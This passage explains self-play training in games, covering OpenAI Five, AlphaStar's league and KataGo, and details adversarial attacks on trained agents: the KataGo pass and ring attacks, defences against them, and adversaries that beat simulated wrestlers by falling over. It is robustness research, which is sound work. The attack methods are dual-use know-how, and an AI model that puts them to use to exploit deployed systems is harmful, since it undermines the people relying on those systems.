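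The method could also produce stronger agents than the one that beat the champions. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That run had trouble with one item, Divine Rapier, which drops when its owner dies and can be picked up by the enemy. As the agents began to use it, they got worse against fixed opponents, and they improved again in a run without it. The researchers suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to learn from.

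### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game for two players, who each choose one of three "races", gather resources, build an army and scout the enemy. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others, so there can be cycles in which army A beats army B, B beats C, and C beats A.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article that accompanied the research paper, explains why plain self-play forgot strategies in StarCraft II. Some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that handles ground units well but aircraft badly will lose games when it tries aircraft, so it builds them less often, gets less practice and does even worse with them. Once both sides of self-play have stopped building aircraft, the agent gets no practice against them either.

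Fictitious self-play brings the old strategies back, but DeepMind found that this was not enough, because the agent spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time. It developed a larger system called the league, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The league contained 12 learning agents and a growing collection of their frozen copies. The agents had three roles, which differed mainly in the opponents they met:

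- Main agents, one for each race, were the players DeepMind wanted to produce. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. If they won less than 20% of the time, they played half their games against older versions of the main agents, so that they had something to learn from. After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or running out of time, they left a frozen copy in the league and started again from their initial policy.
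- League exploiters, two for each race, trained against all past players and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They too left copies behind, and then had a 25% chance of starting again.

A main exploiter is much like an adversary, except that its target keeps learning. DeepMind compares it to a friend who helps a player practise against one particular strategy, and concludes that "playing to win is insufficient". Even so, the exploiters received the same reward for a win as the main agents and differed in which opponents they had to beat.

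Training the league took a lot of computation. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors, and together they produced almost 900 frozen players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source study that reimplemented the league, found that one exploiter training period of the original length took more than ten days on its hardware.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play. The system kept estimates of how often each agent beat each frozen player. Agent A then met player B with probability

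f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), summed over all candidates C.

The usual weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and three old opponents, the calculation looks like this:

| A's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% |

An even draw would give each a third of the games. The difference matters more in a large league. Suppose an agent beats 899 players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. With an even draw, it meets the exploiter in about one game in 900, so it can keep losing to it and still win about 95% of its games overall. With squared weights, it meets the exploiter in 26% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as pushing the agent to beat everyone instead of maximising its average result.

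If an opponent is far too strong, the agent loses every game and again learns little. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used the weighting x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. In the example above, it would give 58% of the games to the middle opponent and 21% to each of the others.

### What the league and the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter runs on one map, with one race. The first comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, so a lower figure means the agent forgot more.

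| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, drawn evenly | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play against the latest version produced a strong player that forgot a lot. Playing only past versions reduced forgetting but slowed learning. Mixing the two produced a strong player that forgot less, although its rating was only 21 points above that of plain self-play.

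The exploiters made a larger difference. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points means winning about 84% of games against the earlier agent. A separate measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, then to 62% with league exploiters. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the extra types of agent require considerably more computation.

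In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. The Nash equilibrium of the whole league gave most of its weight to recent players. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players should have kept regaining weight in it.

AlphaStar's training depended on human games. Each agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded matches. During self-play, it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for later results. The designers added a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, and in some games the main agents also received a reward for following a build order or choice of units from a human match. These additions kept a variety of human strategies in use. Unlike OpenAI Five's reward, they gave no credit for gold or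 battles won.

Without human data, the agent reached a rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. Self-play starting from the imitation policy, with no further human guidance, raised this to only 1020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the rating to 1400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1540. The penalty works like the fixed reference policies used to dampen cycling, but here the reference also supplied long sequences of useful actions that random exploration would almost never find.

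AlphaStar also had a limit of 22 actions every five seconds, to keep the contest with humans fair. Doubling the limit lowered its rating from 1540 to 1411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have learned more about controlling its units precisely and less about different strategies.

### The StarCraft ladder

AlphaStar played anonymously against opponents matched by Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final agents played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

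This did not make AlphaStar the best player in the world, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* pointed out. Because the games were anonymous, players could not knowingly study AlphaStar's habits or try the same trick on it twice. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore did not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent through repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz, who advised DeepMind, said he could still see weaknesses.

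### Why populations might be enough

It is not obvious why a few hundred frozen players were enough for the league to work in a game with so many possible strategies. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), several of whom had also worked on AlphaStar, offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" describes the strategies in a game as filling the shape of a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies at that height. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because average players have many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near the top, skill matters more than style, so the cycles become smaller again.

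Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist in many games. In their construction, each strategy uses its opening moves as a code to announce its number. Both players then look up in a prearranged table who should win, and the other player loses on purpose. If each player can send n bits of information while either side can still win, 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down, can have any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

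Nobody would seriously play such strategies. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that they cause trouble in training or that the game narrows towards the top. The researchers tested for the predicted shape in experiments with nine games. They sampled strategies from each game, found the Nash equilibrium, set aside the strategies it used as one group, and repeated the process with the rest. The group sizes showed the predicted shape in all nine games, though this result depends partly on which strategies the researchers sampled.

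*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games between people on two chess sites. Training on those data converged when the starting population had at least 50 strategies, because the groups were never much larger than that. The threshold of 50 applies to this set of human games and can't be used to estimate how many neural networks a chess program would need.

A population of strategies can escape a cycle if each new member must beat all the existing ones. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. A learner that only has to beat its latest version may keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors. If it must beat both rock and paper, scissors no longer works because it loses to rock, and only the fourth move is left. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version for games that divide into layers, where every strategy in a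 higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A population at least as large as its current layer cannot get stuck in that layer, and it does not need to grow once it is past the widest one.

The proof assumes that training always finds a strategy that beats the whole population if one exists, which isn't guaranteed with neural networks. Real games also may not divide neatly into layers. A specialist exploiter can beat a very strong player but lose to a mediocre one that the strong player beats easily. These three players form a cycle, so they belong in the same layer, along with everything in between. If such exploits are common, the layers are enormous, and so is the population needed to get past them. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, and AlphaStar's exploiters, as signs that training can produce agents with serious weaknesses.

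### When old opponents slow learning down

Every game against an old opponent takes the place of a game against the latest one. Patwa (2026) tested this trade-off in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, using small training runs of 320,000 games that each took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop. Big 2 is a card game in which four players each try to get rid of their cards first. The reward depended on the margin, with losers losing a point for every card left in their hand and the winner collecting the total.

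The agents trained against their current version, against a mixture that included up to 20 saved versions, or against a fixed set of rules called Smart. Patwa then tested each one in 1,000 games against three copies of a simple opponent, where an equally good player would win 25%. These are the win rates with PPO, the learning algorithm that OpenAI Five also used:

| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy player | Against Smart |
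|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved versions included | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Self-play with the current version came first in every test, even against Smart. It also came first with a second learning algorithm, beating the mixture that included saved versions by 4 to 6 points. Patwa's explanation is that old versions make mistakes the learner can already exploit, while a fixed opponent exposes it to only a narrow part of the game.

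The differences with PPO are small for a single training run. With 1,000 test games per agent, chance alone could easily produce the 2.9-point gap against Smart. The methods also received different amounts of training data. In current-version self-play, the agent learned from all four players' decisions. When saved versions took some of the seats, the agent did not learn from their decisions, so the same number of games supplied fewer examples.

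Patwa did not test the agents against their own past versions or train adversaries against them, so the study cannot show whether self-play against the current version caused more forgetting. AlphaStar's comparison runs did measure forgetting. In those runs, the agent that played only its latest version was stronger than agents that played only past versions, but it forgot more.

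## Go: superhuman play and the simple attacks that beat it

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and 2018, became far better at Go than any human by playing against themselves and learning from the final result. They used no human games, extra rewards or league of opponents. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source program of the same kind. The adversary beat KataGo in almost every game, although a novice can beat the adversary.

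In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after a few extra points, called komi, are added to White's score to compensate for moving second. Komi usually includes half a point to prevent ties.

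### How search and network improve each other

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program uses these outputs to look ahead. Each step of this search, called a visit, adds one position to a tree of possible continuations.

The search has to decide which move to examine next. In the form that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out, it picks the move c with the highest value of

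V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined after move c, p(c) is the network's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of positions examined after it, and N is the total number examined, including the current one. The constant α controls how readily the search tries neglected moves. Suppose there are three possible moves, the search has examined 100 positions beyond the current one, and α is 1:

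| Move | Network's probability | Positions examined | Average chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75 | 0.55 | 0.642 |
| B | 20% | 15 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 0.62 | 0.711 |

The next visit goes to C, which the network gave a low probability but which has scored well so far. If it keeps scoring well, C gets more and more of the visits, and the program will probably play it.

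After the game, the network trains on every position that occurred. For each one, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves a,

where z is the final result, +1 or −1, v is the network's prediction of it, and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a. The first part makes the network better at predicting who wins. The second makes its move probabilities more like the conclusions of the search. If C ended up with 60% of the visits, the network's probability for C moves from 10% towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and gets further with the same number of visits. The only information from outside this loop is the rules of Go and the result of each game.

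AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero used much the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Several groups then built open versions, including ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, overtook ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 running for a day). By the time of the attacks, it had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, its network was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that with 4,096 search visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human.

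According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), no professional now expects to beat a top program on even terms, and the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone head start for an even game against today's KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. He had put his chances at about 10%. He lost the first game but won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying he still could not be confident of winning consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest it is smaller than the six stones some analysts had proposed.

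### Half a point is enough

A Go program trained only on wins and losses ignores the margin of victory. It chooses a move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 97% chance of winning by 20 points.

Ignoring the margin of victory is sensible if only the win matters, but it leads to strange play when a program is so far ahead that almost every move wins. Its estimates for different moves then differ only slightly, and many of those differences are errors, so it may throw away points for no reason. Go players noticed that AlphaGo often gave up points late in games it was winning. A program that is far behind has the opposite problem, because every move seems to lose. Both problems are a nuisance for people who use the program to study endgames, and the second matters in handicap games, where the stronger side starts behind.

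KataGo's search adds a smaller term for the expected margin to its estimate of who will win. Between two moves that are about equally likely to win, it chooses the one expected to win by more. KataGo therefore doesn't play only to win, and it trains on self-play games in which both sides give a little weight to the score. Its project page lists predicting the score and playing handicap games "reasonably" among its abilities. The network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board and what the opponent will play next, but those predictions only speed up training and do not affect its choice of moves.

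The score term did not make KataGo reckless when behind. Shin, who started every game ahead, said its weakness was being "too perfect" and that it did not take desperate risks. Both players can see everything in Go, so a gamble pays off only if the opponent makes a mistake, and a program that practises against its equal has little chance to learn which mistakes a weaker player would make.

A designer can also make the winning margin matter without rewarding it. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes how KataGo trained on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical collection of very hard problems. Because the aim was to find the best possible score, the training set the komi for each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, with a little random variation. If Black should finish five points ahead, White receives about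 five points. A careless move that loses one point can then lose the game, so rewarding only wins still teaches precise play.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack using little compute could still find weaknesses in a program this strong. They froze one KataGo network, the strongest available when they ran their main experiments, and trained an adversary to beat it. Earlier adversaries of this kind had beaten simulated wrestlers, but the wrestlers were below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill.

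The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not use its internal weights. Training resembled KataGo's own, with three main changes:

- The adversary played every game against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have started to imitate its target.
- In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. This ignores KataGo's own search but is cheap. A more exact version repeats KataGo's whole search at every reply, which makes it hundreds of times more expensive if KataGo uses hundreds of visits.
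- The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo. It therefore began against an early version and moved on to stronger ones whenever its win rate passed a threshold. In the second attack, KataGo's search budget then rose too.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. A win over KataGo alone would not have shown that it had a specific weakness, since a better Go player would also beat it.

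### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo ended its games. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which programmers use because a computer can apply them to any final position, a game ends when both players pass in turn. Each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in an area that borders only their stones.

People finish a game differently. Once neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass. By convention, they then agree which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. If they disagree, the rules let them play on or ask a referee.

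The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo's position was much stronger. Human players would have removed the scattered stones and declared KataGo the winner. KataGo passed when it appeared to have won, but the adversary was ahead under the formal rules, so it passed too and ended the game. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, the empty areas around them bordered both colours and counted for neither side. The rules used in these games automatically remove such stones from an area if its owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing it, but KataGo had stopped playing before making its territory that secure.

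With KataGo playing without search, this adversary won 99.9% of games after 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of what KataGo's training had taken.

KataGo lost under the rules it had trained with, which is how Wang and colleagues answer the objection that it had played properly by human standards and lost on a technicality. During training, the rules varied from game to game, the network received the current rules as input, and this rule set was the most common one. Wang and colleagues also switched off the optional features that make KataGo behave more like a human at the end of a game. The attack therefore exposed an error, although many Go players would not consider it an error in Go. KataGo had not fully learned the difference between a position that people would call won and one that the scoring rule counts as won.

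The attack was also fragile. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games with the search that used more compute and 15% with the one that used less. The researchers patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was certain not to change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch barely weakened KataGo, which won 456 of 1,000 games against the original version.

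### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced a very different adversary. It places a group of stones where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones gradually join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human amateur almost always would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring.

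For most of the game, KataGo typically gives itself a chance of winning above 99%. It often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Here are the adversary's results, using 600 visits per move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
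| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The search uses the network to choose which lines to explore, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the moves that would capture it.

This attack took 2,223 GPU-days, much more compute than the first. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An individual is unlikely to find the attack this way, but training a second KataGo would take far more compute.

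The adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, includes a game in which Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it convincingly. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it searched as if its opponent were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that it would have won with an accurate model of Wang. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats Wang, and Wang beats the adversary, which is the kind of cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for. This cycle stretches from a novice to a superhuman program, whereas the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues suggests that cycles should be small near the top of a game.

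People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

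Some commenters on the LessWrong article *Go has been un-solved* objected that the computer had beaten KataGo and the human had merely carried out its plan. Others compared the human to a chess player who prepares an opening with a computer. This makes little difference to KataGo's robustness, because a person can understand the attack, adapt it during a game, and use it without the adversary or access to KataGo's network.

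The adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Even so, it loses to novices and should not have won any of these games. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand on selected positions, and all three badly misjudged the rings. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The weakness therefore does not come from a peculiarity of KataGo's code or its score term.

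### Why self-play did not find the flaw

Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network has to pass information along the chain one step at a time. If the count arriving from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the count passed west is four. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can come back to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties two or three times, and treat a ring with three liberties left as if it had six or nine.

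Wu says he is more than 70% confident that something like this, together with a lack of examples, is the main cause. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged them correctly. Wang and colleagues found related evidence inside the network by comparing positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The network's signals were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the signals in the same places.

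Millions of games of self-play did not correct the mistake because it rarely affects who wins. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that professional games produce a notable case only every few years. Handling them perfectly would change the result of at most one game in a thousand, so training does little to replace a simple counting method that otherwise works.

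But rings are rare partly because of self-play. Both sides use the same network, which fails to recognise that attacking a ring would work. The side that could attack therefore does not steer the game towards a ring, and the other side does not learn to avoid one. The self-play games then contain few rings and no evidence that they are dangerous.

Such positions are rare in normal play, so the flaw has little effect on KataGo's results against players who do not know about it, or on its analysis of most human games. But an opponent who knows the weakness can create a ring in nearly every game. A flaw that barely lowers a program's average strength can therefore still make it highly exploitable, if opponents can force the positions that expose it.

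### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences by training new adversaries against each defended program, since a program that resists only known attacks may simply have memorised them.

The first defence was to start just 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the attack. Wu saw large changes in KataGo's predictions within two months, which supports his view that examples had been scarce. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer worked, winning none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, Wang and colleagues' adversary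 won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Further training produced adversaries that beat the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 in more than 47% of games.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back at once. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary has arranged the stones so that when KataGo cannot recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule makes illegal, so a simple lack of information does not easily explain the mistake.

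The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could handle the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained until it could beat KataGo again or reached a limit on computation. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest in ordinary self-play. With enough search, it soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained against. The final adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The undefended KataGo beat the defended one in 66% of games, also at 4,096 visits.

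Both sides in this arms race kept what they had learned. The defended programs generally continued to beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries beat all the earlier defended programs. One reader of *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that the race would instead go in circles, with KataGo learning to defend against rings in one corner, then meeting them in the next and forgetting the first. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings, not the general principle, so a slightly different size, location or inner group was enough to fool it again. Human players see these differences as minor and find the attack no harder to stop.

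For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This should have fixed the weakness if its only cause was the step-by-step passing of information. They trained the new program from scratch on its own games for 563 GPU-days, and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained for another 409 GPU-days still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

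The table gives the main results. The training column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversaries it started from, with the training of the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
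| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary in the seventh row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, and no adversary that faced a defended KataGo did as well at high search as the original had done against the undefended program. The vision transformer had trained for much less time than its attacker, so its result shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that a fully trained one would take little compute to exploit.

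The transformer experiment also narrows down the cause, because a program without convolutions made the same kind of mistake. Wu's account of double counting may still describe what happens in convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They cannot rule out that neural networks have a more general weakness, or that a larger transformer would do better. They suggest trying populations of opponents or the regularisation used in DeepNash, and training adversaries with less computation. In their arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limited how many different attacks the defender could practise against.

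### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's public training run continues. By April 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 93 million games, and two strong new networks had come out that spring. The project's updates list stronger networks, faster software and boards of up to 50 × 50 points, but no further work on rings. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the current ones. Shin's victory in 2026 doesn't show whether the attacks still work either. He had studied KataGo for months, but The Korea Times describes his deciding game as calm territorial play from a two-stone start.

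The KataGo project's ratings don't show whether a network has the flaw, because they come from games between KataGo networks. A network's rating can rise even while it and its opponents all misjudge the same ring of stones. To find out whether the current networks judge rings better, someone would have to train an adversary against them.

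## Simulated wrestling and hide-and-seek: new skills and exploited loopholes

An agent that controls a body in a physics simulation has far more freedom than one that plays Go, where the software accepts only a pass or a stone on a legal point. If the simulated agent trains only to win, it may learn a tackle or a feint that nobody described to it, or a way to exploit an error in the simulation.

### From standing up to winning

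*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced four contests for two types of simulated body, a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In Run to Goal, the two agents race past each other to opposite ends. You Shall Not Pass has a runner and a blocker, and Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. A win scored 1,000 points and a loss −1,000. A draw in Sumo also scored −1,000 for each side, so neither could gain by stalling.

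A humanoid that moves at random falls over. It would almost never win by chance, so a reward for winning alone would give it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began with a reward for basic movement at every step. In Sumo, a humanoid gained 5 points for each step it spent upright and lost 5 for each step it did not. It also lost points for being far from the centre of the ring, and for effort and hard impacts. The reward at step t was

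r(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · R(t),

where s(t) is the movement reward and R(t) is the result of the contest, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. When α was one half, standing upright earned 2.5 points a step and winning earned 500. The movement reward played a part in only about 10–15% of training, and after that the result was all that counted.

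Kick and Defend was an exception because a successful defender received 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

The agents learned moves that the reward did not specify. Blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Sumo humanoids took up a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the ball to fool the defender. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Competitive Self Play*, also lists catching and diving for the ball.

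The early movement reward does not explain these skills. Bansal and colleagues trained other agents whose movement reward never faded, and agents whose reward had switched to winning clearly beat them in Sumo and in both roles of the penalty game. With a permanent movement reward, Sumo agents only stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. Defenders learned to stand but not to defend, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

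Some of the skill carried over to another task. The researchers put a Sumo-trained humanoid by itself in simulated wind and compared it with one trained only to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 of 500 steps and the walker 179. In the strongest, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. OpenAI's description of the walkers as falling over immediately overstates the difference, although the first 50 steps of each trial had no wind.

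### Agents that fit only one opponent

Bansal and colleagues found that when two agents trained against each other's latest version, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training worked better when each agent played randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. To find out how old those versions should be, they trained Sumo agents in four ways and played them against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. Many games were draws, so the columns do not average 50%.

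| Training opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

The best choice of opponent depended on the body. An untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring, but an untrained humanoid falls within a few steps, so an agent learns very little from playing against it.

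Training against older versions of an opponent did not solve the whole problem, because those versions all came from the same training run. After long training, agents had adapted so closely to one opponent that they failed against opponents from other runs, which had learned the same game from different random starting weights. Their win rates also swung as each side adjusted to the other. The remedy was to train several policies at once and draw each opponent at random from the past and present versions of all of them. With a pool of three policies, the best humanoid did significantly better than the best one from three separate self-play runs. The pool made little difference for the ant, perhaps because ants from different runs fought similarly.

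Agents could also overfit to their surroundings. When the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned to kick it only from there. Starting with full variation made learning too difficult, so the researchers began with a little variation and then increased it.

### Winning by falling over

Bansal and colleagues published their trained agents, which became the first targets of the kind of attack that later beat KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze these agents and trained an adversary against each one, rewarding it only for winning. The frozen agents had trained for at least 680 million steps against old versions of their opponents, while each adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

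In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary took the blocker's place and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner's network receives the positions of its opponent's joints as part of its input. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the adversary was disrupting the runner through this input, so they replaced it with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner could then no longer see what its opponent was doing. These are the blocker's win rates:

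| | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Losing sight of the opponent made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary, which had therefore learned very little about blocking.

The runner failed because the adversary found particular positions that made it lose its balance, not simply because it had never met an opponent lying on the floor. Opponents that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, even though random movement produced activity in the victims' networks nearly as unusual as the adversary did. In Kick and Defend, limp and random opponents won as many as 30–50% of games, so unfamiliarity may explain more of the result there.

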